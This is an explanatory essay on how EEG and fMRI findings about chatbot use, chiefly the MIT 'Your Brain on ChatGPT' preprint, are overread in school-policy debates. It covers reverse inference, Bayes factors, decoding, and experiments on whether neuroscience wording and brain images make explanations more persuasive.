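# How Brain Evidence About AI Harms Is Overread in Policy Debates

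## What brain recordings measure and how a finding becomes a rule

Neuroscientists can record brain activity during almost any task that people can do sitting still, and since 2025 some have recorded people who use AI chatbots. Their instruments pick up electrical or blood-oxygen signals, which are not measures of intelligence, knowledge or health. Campaigners and journalists have nonetheless cited the recordings as evidence that AI damages thinking, and the argument now appears in proposals to keep AI out of schools.

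The best-known case began on 10 June 2025, when Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). It is a preprint, meaning a paper made public before peer review, about 54 people who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool at all. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest "connectivity" in its brain signals. Ten months later a coalition asked for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI from preschool to twelfth grade. The text of that request, Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), lists the preprint among its sources for the claim that such products impede children's reasoning, creativity and critical thinking. (Fairplay is a US nonprofit that campaigns against the technology industry's influence on children.)

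A lot of ground lies between a voltage on the scalp of a university student in Boston and a rule for an eight-year-old's classroom.

### What EEG and fMRI record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage through electrodes on the scalp, usually fixed in a cap. Most of the signal comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where large populations of cells are arranged so that their tiny currents add up instead of cancelling out. According to *EEG-Informed fMRI*, a review of ways to combine EEG with fMRI, the voltage mainly reflects the input these cells receive from other cells.

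EEG is good at timing and poor at location. It tracks changes within about 1 to 10 milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, and each electrode pools activity from roughly 10 square centimetres, a figure from the review *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*. Activity in deep brain structures, including some that are very important for memory, is hard to locate with EEG. The MIT team listed this among its study's limits, as the technology news site The Decoder reported.

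Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has roughly the opposite strengths. It measures brain activity only indirectly, by tracking the balance of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood, which shifts when nerve cells work harder. It can locate a change to within 1 to 3 millimetres and can reach deep regions. But the blood responds slowly, so the signal peaks four to five seconds after the activity that caused it. The person also has to lie still inside a scanner, which is one reason a team studying people as they write essays would choose EEG.

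Neither method records thoughts, skills or memories. Analysts typically compare activity under two conditions, or ask how activity in one region relates to activity in another. According to *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, such comparisons "tell us little" about what the activity represents. A higher reading does not mean that a person is more able, and a recording made during a task covers only that task, not the month after it. EEG does not produce a picture of the brain, which is presumably why Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked people discussing their work to avoid the term "brain scans". They also asked people to avoid "brain damage" and "harm".

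### Frequency bands and connectivity

An EEG trace mixes rhythms of different speeds, which analysts sort into frequency bands: delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12 or 13, depending on the author), beta (up to 30) and gamma (above that). The bands are conventions for grouping rhythms by speed, not names of mental activities, and the same band appears in very different tasks.

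For each band an analyst can ask how strong the rhythm is at one electrode, which is its power. Or the analyst can ask how the rhythms at two electrodes relate to each other, and that is connectivity. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, explain the idea with a toy example. Take two rhythms and observe them four times. If one always runs a quarter of a cycle behind the other, the relation is perfectly consistent, and it counts as full synchrony even though the peaks never coincide. If the lag is zero the first time, then a quarter, a half and three quarters of a cycle, the four observations cancel out and the synchrony is nil. A common measure of this, coherence, is

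$$\mathrm{coh}_{xy} = \frac{|S_{xy}|}{\sqrt{S_{xx}\,S_{yy}}}$$

where $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ are the average power of the two signals at a given frequency, and $S_{xy}$ is an average of their product that grows large only when the lag between them stays steady. The result lies between 0 and 1. The MIT team used a directed measure, which also estimates which of the two signals leads.

Lower connectivity means that signals at different places on the head had a weaker statistical relation during the recording. It does not mean that tissue has died or that links between nerve cells have been lost. Analysts compute connectivity from the signals alone, "regardless of direct anatomical connections" (*Beyond tractography in brain connectivity mapping with dMRI morphometry and functional networks*), and over short periods it can differ from the physical wiring. It also changes with what a person is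 doing. When some of the MIT participants switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had written unaided from the start.

Measured connectivity can also differ without any change in how brain regions coordinate. One source of activity can reach several electrodes at once and make them look connected. Bastos and Schoffelen simulated two sources, kept the true coupling between them fixed, and made one source stronger. The measured connectivity still changed. Comparing two conditions removes some of this error but not all, and Bastos and Schoffelen warn that such findings are "prone to being over-interpreted".

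### Less effort now, less ability later

Much of the worry about AI in schools is about cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool. People did this long before chatbots, with shopping lists and phones that store numbers. It can have drawbacks. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers could type out a list of words to help them memorise it, and later felt highly confident that a rogue word had been on the list all along.

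Offloading lowers effort almost by definition, because that is what the tool is for. Whether it also lowers ability is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned participants to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire about mental effort, attention and depth of thought. The ChatGPT group scored lower. This is decent evidence of a momentary drop in engagement, at least as participants reported it. But "lazy thinkers" describes what people are like in general, and a questionnaire after one writing task cannot establish that.

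Research on satellite navigation better separated the effects of using a device from the effects that remain when it is off. Several experiments had shown that people who follow GPS directions learn less about the route than people who use a map or no aid. Those experiments didn't show whether years of GPS use make someone worse at finding the way without it. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) noted that nobody had yet studied this question, and it tested people's own navigation instead of inferring the answer from the earlier experiments. It concluded that habitual GPS use does harm spatial memory when people navigate on their own.

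### Six steps from a recording to a rule

To get from a brain recording to a school rule, someone has to establish, or assume, all of the following:

1. The signal differed between the groups.
2. The difference reflects a certain mental process, such as less effort.
3. The people with the weaker signal learned less.
4. The effect lasts.
5. It holds for other ages, tasks and tools.
6. A given rule would help.

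Each of these can be true while the next one is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. An EEG study with enough participants and sound statistics can show that a signal differed. Inferring a mental process from that difference is already contentious. Kosmyna herself said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it might accompany deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that variation in the theta and alpha bands may come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lack of motivation.

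To find out whether a tool affects learning, researchers have to test people without it after the work is done. Lower effort alone isn't enough evidence, because people who put less effort into something they can already do may lose nothing. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to check again weeks or months later on people who kept using the tool. Kosmyna told the magazine that her study, which covered a few dozen people over a short time, could not show whether habitual chatbot use reshapes thinking in the long term.

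The gap between this study and the 2026 proposals is clearest in the people and products they cover. The participants were students aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston. They had 20 minutes to answer an essay question from a college admission test, and the ChatGPT group's only source was GPT-4o. Fairplay's proposed pause would cover children from preschool up, and products including reading tutors and study assistants. Adults may be a poor guide to children even for the brain signal itself. In *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children*, Soltanlou, Artemenko and colleagues (2018) predicted that multiplication practice would lower theta power in children, although earlier work pointed to a rise in adults.

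Even solid proof of a lasting loss in children would not settle which rule to adopt. A ban on classroom products would not stop pupils from using a chatbot on their phones at home. A school might do better to move essay writing into the classroom, or to let pupils use a chatbot only after they have written a first draft. Finding out whether a rule works means comparing schools that adopt it with schools that do not.

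Uncertainty also accumulates across the claims. Suppose a reader accepts that the signals differed and gives each of the other five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three, which is lower than most people would guess.

Overreading means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion from a study than its design and data support, by skipping one or more of the steps in the list. "Connectivity was lower, so AI is eroding children's minds" skips nearly all the steps between the brain signal and the claim about children. Someone who fills a gap with evidence from elsewhere, or openly calls a step a guess, is not overreading.

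### The calculator

The calculator, which no longer alarms many people, is a useful test of the list. Someone who multiplies 7 by 13 in their head has to work out 70, remember it, work out 21 and add the two. *Cortical oxygen consumption in mental arithmetic as a function of task difficulty* summarises a meta-analysis of 53 fMRI data sets that links particular areas of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to carrying and to multi-step problems. One would expect those areas to be less active when the same person uses a calculator. Even the step from that drop in activity to a mental process looks safe here, because we know which operations the calculator replaced.

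A weaker brain signal during arithmetic doesn't necessarily mean that a person is getting worse at it. Soltanlou and colleagues had 20 fifth-graders practise a set of multiplication problems for two weeks, and recorded their brain activity with EEG and with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen near the brain's surface. The children became faster and more accurate on the problems they had practised. Part of the left parietal lobe, toward the back of the head, was also less active during the harder practised problems than during matched unpractised ones, mostly because activity had gone up on the unpractised ones. After one practice session, the signal already differed between the two sets of problems, but performance did not yet show a reliable benefit from practice.

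Arithmetic tests are the way to find out whether calculators hold children back, but their results are not simple to interpret either. A Brookings Institution study from around 2001, discussed in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Kids Crunch Numbers*, found that pupils who did not use calculators every day tended to score higher in mathematics. But the heaviest users also tended to be minority pupils from low-income families, so the calculators may have had little to do with the gap. Someone could still make a reasonable case for keeping calculators out of primary school, for example by arguing that children should know their multiplication tables by heart, but an image showing low activity in the prefrontal cortex would add very little to that case.

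A conclusion about AI can likewise be true even when someone has overread a study to support it. Fairplay's statement does not depend on the MIT preprint alone. It also cites research in which students who studied with chatbots did worse on tests, and it makes arguments about privacy and mental health that have nothing to do with EEG. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on the kinds of problem that AI can easily do. Students later did worse on supervised tests, and the effect lasted. This before-and-after comparison has weaknesses, since much else changed for students in those years, but supervised test results are much closer to what schools want to know than the connectivity between two electrodes.

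## Why a brain signal does not identify a mental process

Reading a weaker brain signal as a sign of less effort is a reverse inference, a conclusion from brain activity that a particular mental process took place. Neuroscientists debated such inferences long before chatbots, mostly over fMRI studies of topics such as pain, moral judgement and politics.

### The argument and its flaw

Most brain-imaging experiments reason from mental processes to brain signals. Researchers give people a task, such as reading words, that they think involves particular mental processes, and observe which brain signals follow. This is called forward inference, and it supports statements like "when people process language, area Z tends to be active".

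In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote out what researchers often did next:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were engaged in process X.
3. So the people doing task A were engaged in process X.

Poldrack saw an "epidemic" of this reasoning in fMRI papers, and admitted that his own papers used it too. One of his examples was a study in which people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Punishing activated the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing felt rewarding. Another team found more striatal activity in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding. Both conclusions depend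 on the striatum responding to little besides reward.

Inferring process X from activity in area Z is an example of affirming the consequent. It is like reasoning that because there are clouds whenever it rains, it must be raining when there are clouds. That would be valid if clouds appeared only when it rained, and a reverse inference would be valid if area Z were active only when process X took place. Brain areas are rarely that selective. Activity in area Z can still be evidence for process X, and Poldrack's main contribution was to ask how much more likely it makes that process.

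### Measuring the support with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. For a mental process $M$ and a brain signal $S$, it reads

$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S \mid M)\,P(M) + P(S \mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M)}$$

- $P(M \mid S)$, the posterior, is the probability that the process took place, given that the signal appeared.
- $P(M)$, the prior, is the probability that the process took place before anyone looked at the signal. It depends on the task.
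- $P(\neg M)$ is the probability that the process did not take place, which is $1 - P(M)$.
- $P(S \mid M)$ is how often the signal appears when the process takes place.
- $P(S \mid \neg M)$ is how often the signal appears when the process does not take place.

Suppose the prior probability that a mental process is occurring is 0.5, and a brain signal appears in 60 percent of cases with the process and 40 percent of cases without it. Of 200 recordings, 100 would involve the process, and 60 of those would show the signal. Of the 100 without the process, 40 would also show the signal. So 60 of the 100 recordings with the signal involve the process, and seeing the signal raises the probability of the process only from 0.5 to 0.6.

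If the signal instead appears in only 5 percent of cases without the process, and nothing else changes, there are 60 true cases and 5 false ones. The probability that the process is present when the signal appears is then 60 out of 65, or about 0.92. Forward inference alone cannot distinguish these two situations, because a study that records only people engaged in the process finds the signal 60 percent of the time in both. The situations differ in the signal's selectivity, meaning how far it appears with one mental process and not with others.

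Poldrack tried to estimate selectivity for the inference that activity in Broca's area (a patch of the left frontal lobe) means that a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how often researchers had reported activity within a 20-millimetre-wide cube around a point in the area. They had reported it in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8 percent). With a prior of 0.5, the posterior probability that the person is processing language is 0.69.

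He also gave the result as a Bayes factor of 2.3, meaning that the evidence multiplies the odds by 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and above 10 is strong. The table applies the formula to the two invented cases and to Broca's area, for three priors.

| Signal appears with / without the process | Bayes factor | Posterior if prior is 0.2 | Posterior if prior is 0.5 | Posterior if prior is 0.8 |
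|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 19% / 8% (Broca's area and language) | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 60% / 5% | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Someone who was already 80 percent sure that a task involved language processing becomes 90 percent sure after seeing activity in Broca's area, and may credit the scan with confidence they mostly had before seeing it. Researchers tend to use reverse inference, which infers a mental process from brain activity, when the experiment did not directly manipulate that process. Poldrack pointed out that the prior probability that the process was involved is usually fairly low in those cases.

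The Bayes factor of 2.3 is a rough figure. BrainMap sorted studies into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", which may not match how the mind is organised, and it includes only what researchers chose to study and managed to publish. The Bayes factor also falls with the size of the cube, from 4.5 at 4 millimetres to 1.7 at 40. Broca's area, as brain atlases often draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from "activity in Broca's area" is probably towards the weak end of that range. I expect the evidence is no stronger for many less famous pairings of area and process, though Poldrack calculated only this one.

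### Love, disgust and the insula

On 1 October 2011 the New York Times printed "You Love Your iPhone. Literally," an opinion article by Martin Lindstrom, who had written a bestseller on the use of brain scans in marketing. To find out whether iPhones were addictive, he and a neuromarketing firm used fMRI to scan eight men and eight women, aged 18 to 25, while they heard and saw a ringing iPhone. He wrote that the most striking result was activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, which he linked to love and compassion. He concluded that his subjects were in love with their phones, not addicted to them.

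Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies. They added that in research on decision making, it is associated with negative emotions more often than with positive ones. In the unabridged letter, which Poldrack (2011) posted as *NYT Letter to the Editor*, they also objected that the newspaper had published "extravagant claims" based on data that had not gone through scientific review.

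The theorem puts a ceiling on what Lindstrom's result could show. Suppose that love always activates the insula, and take one third as the overall rate at which the insula is active. The posterior can then be at most three times the prior. A reader who gave a 2 percent chance that a ringtone arouses love could go up to 6 percent. (Poldrack's later slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, put the rate for parts of the insula at up to 20 percent of studies, which would allow a factor of five.)

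In *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2011) argued that the front part of the insula responds whenever something grabs a person's attention, and that he would be surprised if any picture or sound shown in a scanner failed to activate it. If he was right, the signal would have appeared whether or not people felt love, so it was no evidence that they did. Yarkoni also thought a scan was the wrong way to test for addiction, since doctors define addiction by behaviour, such as being unable to stop even when it means losing a job or a family.

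In November 2007 the same newspaper had run an article that inferred voters' feelings from their brain activity as they looked at presidential candidates. Some of its authors worked for a company that sold fMRI marketing studies. *Growing Pain for fMRI* reports that Poldrack considered this closer to astrology than to science. People who disliked the candidate John Edwards had shown more insula activity when they saw pictures of him, and the article took this as evidence of disgust. Within four years, the newspaper had published one article that treated insula activity as evidence of disgust and another that treated it as evidence of love.

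Lindstrom's response, a comment under his name below Poldrack's post *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times*, was that the firm had used "standardized answering methods and completely reproducible results". Another commenter, Jared Van Snellenberg, answered with an analogy. When people see pictures of their mothers, a region called the fusiform gyrus becomes active. It also becomes active when they see President Obama, because it responds to faces, but nobody would conclude that they take Obama for their mother.

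### Forward inference as an alternative

Poldrack's paper appeared alongside *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006) by Richard Henson, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who wanted to show what imaging *can* tell us about the mind. Henson uses "forward inference" to mean something more specific than going from task to signal. If one theory implies that two tasks differ in some mental process and another implies that they do not, then qualitatively different patterns of brain activity during the tasks are evidence for the first theory.

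His example comes from memory research. When people recognise a word from an earlier list, sometimes they remember the moment they saw it, and sometimes they just know it was there. Some psychologists think these are two kinds of memory, and others think "knowing" is only a weaker version of "remembering". Henson and his colleagues found a region towards the back of the brain that was more active for remembered words, and one in the right frontal lobe that was more active for known words. If remembering and knowing differed only in memory strength, it would be hard to explain why activity was higher for remembered words in one region and lower in the other.

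This argument works even if the two regions are not selective, as long as the same process does not move from one region to another within the experiment. But it can show only that the tasks differ, and Henson set a fairly demanding test for that. The difference in activity between the tasks must depend on the region, and both regions must respond in the same direction against a common baseline in at least one of the tasks. A signal that is merely weaker in one condition does not pass, because the same process could be running at a lower level.

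Henson also showed how the interpretation of such a result can change. He suspected that the right frontal activity reflected people double-checking an uncertain answer, so his team ran another experiment in which people rated their confidence. The region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether the person had said "old" or "new". This fits the checking explanation and is compatible with the theory that there is only one kind of memory. Henson noted that forward inferences always depend on the theories being compared. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* adds that they are lopsided, because a theory that predicts no difference can gain support only from a null result.

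### Pooling studies and decoding

Poldrack concluded that informal reverse inference was weak and that researchers should replace it with testable ways of inferring mental processes from brain activity. One way to do this was to pool results across studies. In 2010, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues explained in *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0* that a single study can hardly establish selectivity, because it would have to show that a task activates a region and that many other tasks do not. A typical study with 15 to 20 people also detects only some of the regions that really respond, so the few that pass the threshold look more selective than they are. Pooled data had already undermined the popular belief that amygdala activity is a sign of fear, since across studies the amygdala responded at least as much to disgust.

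In 2011 Yarkoni, Poldrack and others released Neurosynth, software that automatically collects the locations of brain activity and the vocabulary from thousands of published papers. For any location, it can estimate the forward probability, which is how often papers about a topic such as pain report activity there, and the reverse probability, which is how likely a paper is to be about pain given activity there. The two can differ greatly. Chang (2012) used the database to study the insula. Nearly every kind of task activated its front part, so the forward probabilities were high across tasks. According to *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016), the reverse analysis linked that part most closely to switching between tasks and holding back a response.

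The Neurosynth database does not settle arguments by itself. When the psychologists Lieberman and Eisenberger used it to claim that another region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, was "selective for pain", Yarkoni, who had built the framework, repeated in *Still not selective* his view that nothing in Neurosynth supported their main conclusions. The use of a word in a paper also does not establish that the mental process it names occurred, and the software cannot reliably distinguish reported increases in brain activity from decreases.

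The other part of the programme was decoding, in which researchers train a computer model on brain recordings labelled with what people were doing, then test it on new recordings, often from different people. In work that Poldrack and Yarkoni describe, one such model identified which of eight tasks a new person was doing more than 80 percent of the time. Another chose correctly among 26 experimental comparisons more than half the time, when guessing would succeed about one time in 26. Brain signals clearly contain a lot of information about what someone is doing, and it is an overreading of Poldrack's 2006 paper to conclude that they do not.

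High accuracy is easier to achieve when there are few possible answers, though. A model that tells faces from houses only has to distinguish those two categories. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) adds that there was little evidence that such models still work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in new populations. A model developed with university students may therefore not work with schoolchildren.

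In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which a signal reliably indicates a mental process, from functional reverse inference, in which the signal is the brain activity that carries out the process. A signal can be predictive without being functional, just as a blood test can indicate diabetes without measuring its cause. A decoding model can rely on any activity that improves its predictions. If people press different buttons in two tasks, activity in the motor cortex can distinguish the tasks without revealing anything about the thinking involved. A model can even give a region that contains no information twice the weight of one that does.

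The most accurate settings also do not give the most trustworthy map. In one study that Weiskopf cites, researchers adjusted the model to make its map of important regions more reproducible. The correlation between maps rose from 0 to 0.5, but accuracy fell from about 72 to 50 percent. His shorter piece *What Decoding Can't Do* adds that these models are not built to track causes.

His objection matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a process took place. A predictive inference is enough for that, and a tested decoder is much better than relying on the processes usually associated with a region. The objection matters more for claims that a brain difference explains a change in ability, because those are claims about causes.

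### When reverse inference is reasonable

Poldrack's critique persuaded some researchers that all reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), a paper on fMRI and coaching, calls this conclusion too pessimistic, and that seems right. The formula shows that a selective signal or a high prior can produce a high posterior, and researchers can work on both.

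Researchers can strengthen the inference from a brain signal to a mental process by looking for selectivity in large databases, or by using smaller regions and combinations of regions. They can also restrict the question. In Poldrack and Yarkoni's example, a certain pattern during a reading task may be good evidence that people are recognising written letters, even if the same pattern means something else in other tasks. Decoding studies of pain do well partly because they restrict the question in this way. Weiskopf describes an experiment in which a model distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. That gives a Bayes factor of about 13, which counts as strong evidence, but only for a setting where the sole alternative to painful heat is less heat.

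Researchers can raise the prior with evidence that does not come from the brain. Poldrack's example was a study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion. They also measured how long people took to answer. People who approved of pushing a man to his death to save others took longer than those who disapproved, as one would expect if they had to override an emotional reaction, and impersonal dilemmas showed the opposite pattern. Poldrack thought these response times strengthened the inference. However, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues that the imaging part of Greene's theory still fails because of the reverse-inference problem, since the regions take part in many processes.

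Evidence from brain damage can also help identify the mental process behind a brain signal. The Neurocritic's blog post on the iPhone article, *New York Times on Addiction and The Insula* (2011), suggested that Lindstrom would need to show that people lose the ability to feel love after a stroke in the insula.

Where none of this is available, a reverse inference is still a good way to form a hypothesis, but researchers then have to test it by other means. Much of the trouble comes from reporting the hypothesis as a finding.

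### The same problem in EEG rhythms

The same problem applies to an EEG study of essay writing, although it reports rhythms and connectivity rather than locations in the brain. Poldrack noted in 2006 that the problem affects inferences from any observable data, including behaviour. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of slow responses, which we naturally attribute to a heavier memory load when they occur in a memory test. People also respond more slowly when the images on a screen are smaller, and no psychologist would conclude that small images strain memory.

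*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 guide to recording brain activity with near-infrared light, warns against the kind of inference that appears in debates about AI. According to the guide, activity in a certain part of the prefrontal cortex does not always mean that a person is working hard, and no other brain region maps that simply onto a mental process.

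EEG frequency bands have the same weakness. Alpha rhythms at the back of the head grow stronger when people close their eyes, but they can also grow stronger when people hold something in memory or ignore what is in front of them. Theta rhythms over the middle of the forehead tend to increase when a task demands more of memory and after people make a mistake. Theta also increases as people become drowsy. A rise in theta could therefore mean that someone is thinking harder or getting drowsy, and a fall is just as ambiguous.

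There is reason to expect frequency bands to be less selective than brain regions, since a huge variety of mental states share about five bands. Considering where on the scalp a rhythm appears, and when, narrows the possible states, much as using a smaller cube did for Broca's area. Connectivity might narrow them too. Poldrack suggested that networks of regions could be more selective than single regions if particular processes engage particular networks. This is a hypothesis, and researchers would still have to check how often any given connectivity pattern appears in other mental states.

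Reading a state from EEG can work, as it does in sleep medicine. Technicians routinely identify deep sleep from large, slow delta waves. They can do this because they choose from a short list of possible states, have decades of recordings to compare against, and also measure eye movements and muscle tone. They rely heavily on context too. Similar slow waves appear under deep anaesthesia, and clinicians distinguish the two because they know whether the patient is in a sleep lab or an operating theatre.

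It is hard to infer less mental effort from a weaker brain rhythm during essay writing, because many other things could explain the difference, including looking at a different part of the screen. "Your Brain on ChatGPT", the MIT study, makes this kind of inference from differences in theta and alpha rhythms. To estimate how strongly those differences support the inference, one would need to know how often they appear between groups of writers who are working equally hard.

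## Experiments on whether brain images and neuroscience wording persuade people

A weaker brain rhythm is poor evidence that someone put in less effort, but campaigners and journalists still cite such findings. One popular explanation is that people find anything about the brain unusually convincing. Some psychologists have tested whether mentioning the brain makes an explanation seem better, and others have tested whether adding a picture of a brain does. The claim that pictures have this effect has held up much worse than the claim that wording does.

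### Irrelevant neuroscience in an explanation

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues paired each of 18 psychology findings with either a good explanation or a circular one. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people find it hard to take the viewpoint of someone who lacks their knowledge. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the logic.

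*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts rated how satisfying explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among novices and students, but not among experts, who rated the good explanations lower when they contained it. Researchers call the tendency to rate explanations higher when they contain irrelevant neuroscience "seductive allure".

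Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) listed some problems with the 2008 materials in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. The versions with neuroscience were longer, and people may simply like longer explanations. The extra words also split the circular sentence in two, which made the circularity harder to notice. Fernandez-Duque's team moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence at the end and ran four experiments with 385 American students.

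In the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised students' ratings of explanations by 0.88 points on a 7-point scale. That was more than the 0.70-point advantage of good explanations over circular ones. In the other three experiments, some explanations ended instead with an equally irrelevant sentence from another field, such as a social science sentence about hunter-gatherer societies or a natural science one about gene expression.

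The table shows how many points higher people rated explanations with neuroscience on a 7-point scale. Two rows come from later studies by other teams. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) includes five repeats of the 2008 experiment that used only circular explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) matched text length by using long and short versions both with and without neuroscience.

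| Experiment | People | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, experiment 1 | 91 | no added sentence | 0.88 |
| Experiment 2 | 90 | no added sentence | 0.48 |
| | | social science sentence | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3 | 96 | natural science sentence | 0.33 |
| | | social science sentence | 0.53 |
| Experiment 4 | 108 | natural science sentence | 0.36 |
| | | social science sentence | 0.29 |
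| Michael and colleagues, five replications pooled with the 2008 study | 797 in the replications | circular explanation without neuroscience | 0.40 |
| Weisberg and colleagues, study 1 | 381 | text of the same length | 0.23 |

Length explains only part of the effect, which shrinks but remains when the comparison text is also padded.

It is less clear why information about the brain in particular makes explanations more persuasive. Fernandez-Duque's team first suspected the prestige of the natural sciences, which their students admired much more than the social sciences. But sentences about genes or physics did hardly better than sentences about society (0.20 points better in one experiment, 0.07 worse in the next). The team concluded that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, so a fact about the brain seems relevant to psychology in a way that a fact about DNA does not. Hopkins,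 Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that people preferred explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes in several sciences, not only psychology. The two results are compatible if people are drawn to information from the science one level below the one being explained.

### Choosing between explanations, and who is affected

In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether neuroscience wording can make people choose the worse of two explanations, which ratings of single explanations cannot show. They had 260 people, half of them students and half paid online workers, read a good and a circular explanation of the same finding, then choose the more satisfying one or call them equal. People chose the good explanation 63.5 percent of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the circular one did. The students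 accounted for most of the drop from 63.5 to 51.7 percent. Among the online workers, the difference between those two conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

The team also asked people to justify their choices. Of the justifications that mentioned the brain, 84 percent treated it as a point in the explanation's favour. One person found an explanation "more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others pointed out that naming a place in the brain shows where something happens but doesn't explain why.

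A third study tested whether technical vocabulary was responsible for the higher ratings. Some explanations referred to "brain scans" in general and others to "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". People rated both kinds higher than explanations without neuroscience, with no reliable difference between the two.

Training in neuroscience seems to protect people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, although a first course may not. The neuroscience students in the 2008 study were more drawn to it than the novices were. In an online experiment in German and English, Väth and colleagues had 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, rate explanations adapted from the 2008 set. The added neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. The most expert participants rated circular explanations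 lower when they contained neuroscience.

The same paper also shows how small samples can mislead. From 2008 to 2022, biology and biochemistry students in a compulsory lecture in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, good explanations scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, the opposite of the effect the example was meant to demonstrate. Circular explanations scored about zero either way. The results varied a lot from year to year, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students. In the online experiment, the choice of psychological finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. A study that uses one or two texts can therefore get a result that depends mostly on those texts.

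### Pictures of brains

The claim that brain images are especially persuasive comes mostly from McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008). In its three experiments, American undergraduates read short news-style articles and rated them on a 4-point scale.

In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. The articles contained deliberate errors. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, which is close to the reverse inferences that Poldrack criticised. Students were more likely to agree that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. The second experiment, with 128 students, compared a brain image with a coloured map of activity across the scalp, the kind that EEG produces. The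 brain image did slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance.

The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Of the 108 students, those who saw the article with a brain image agreed more that brain imaging could serve as a lie detector than those who saw it without one. Some students' copies also included criticism from an expert, but this did not reliably change how much they agreed.

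McCabe and Castel reported their findings without exaggeration, giving standardised effect sizes of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40. A standardised effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

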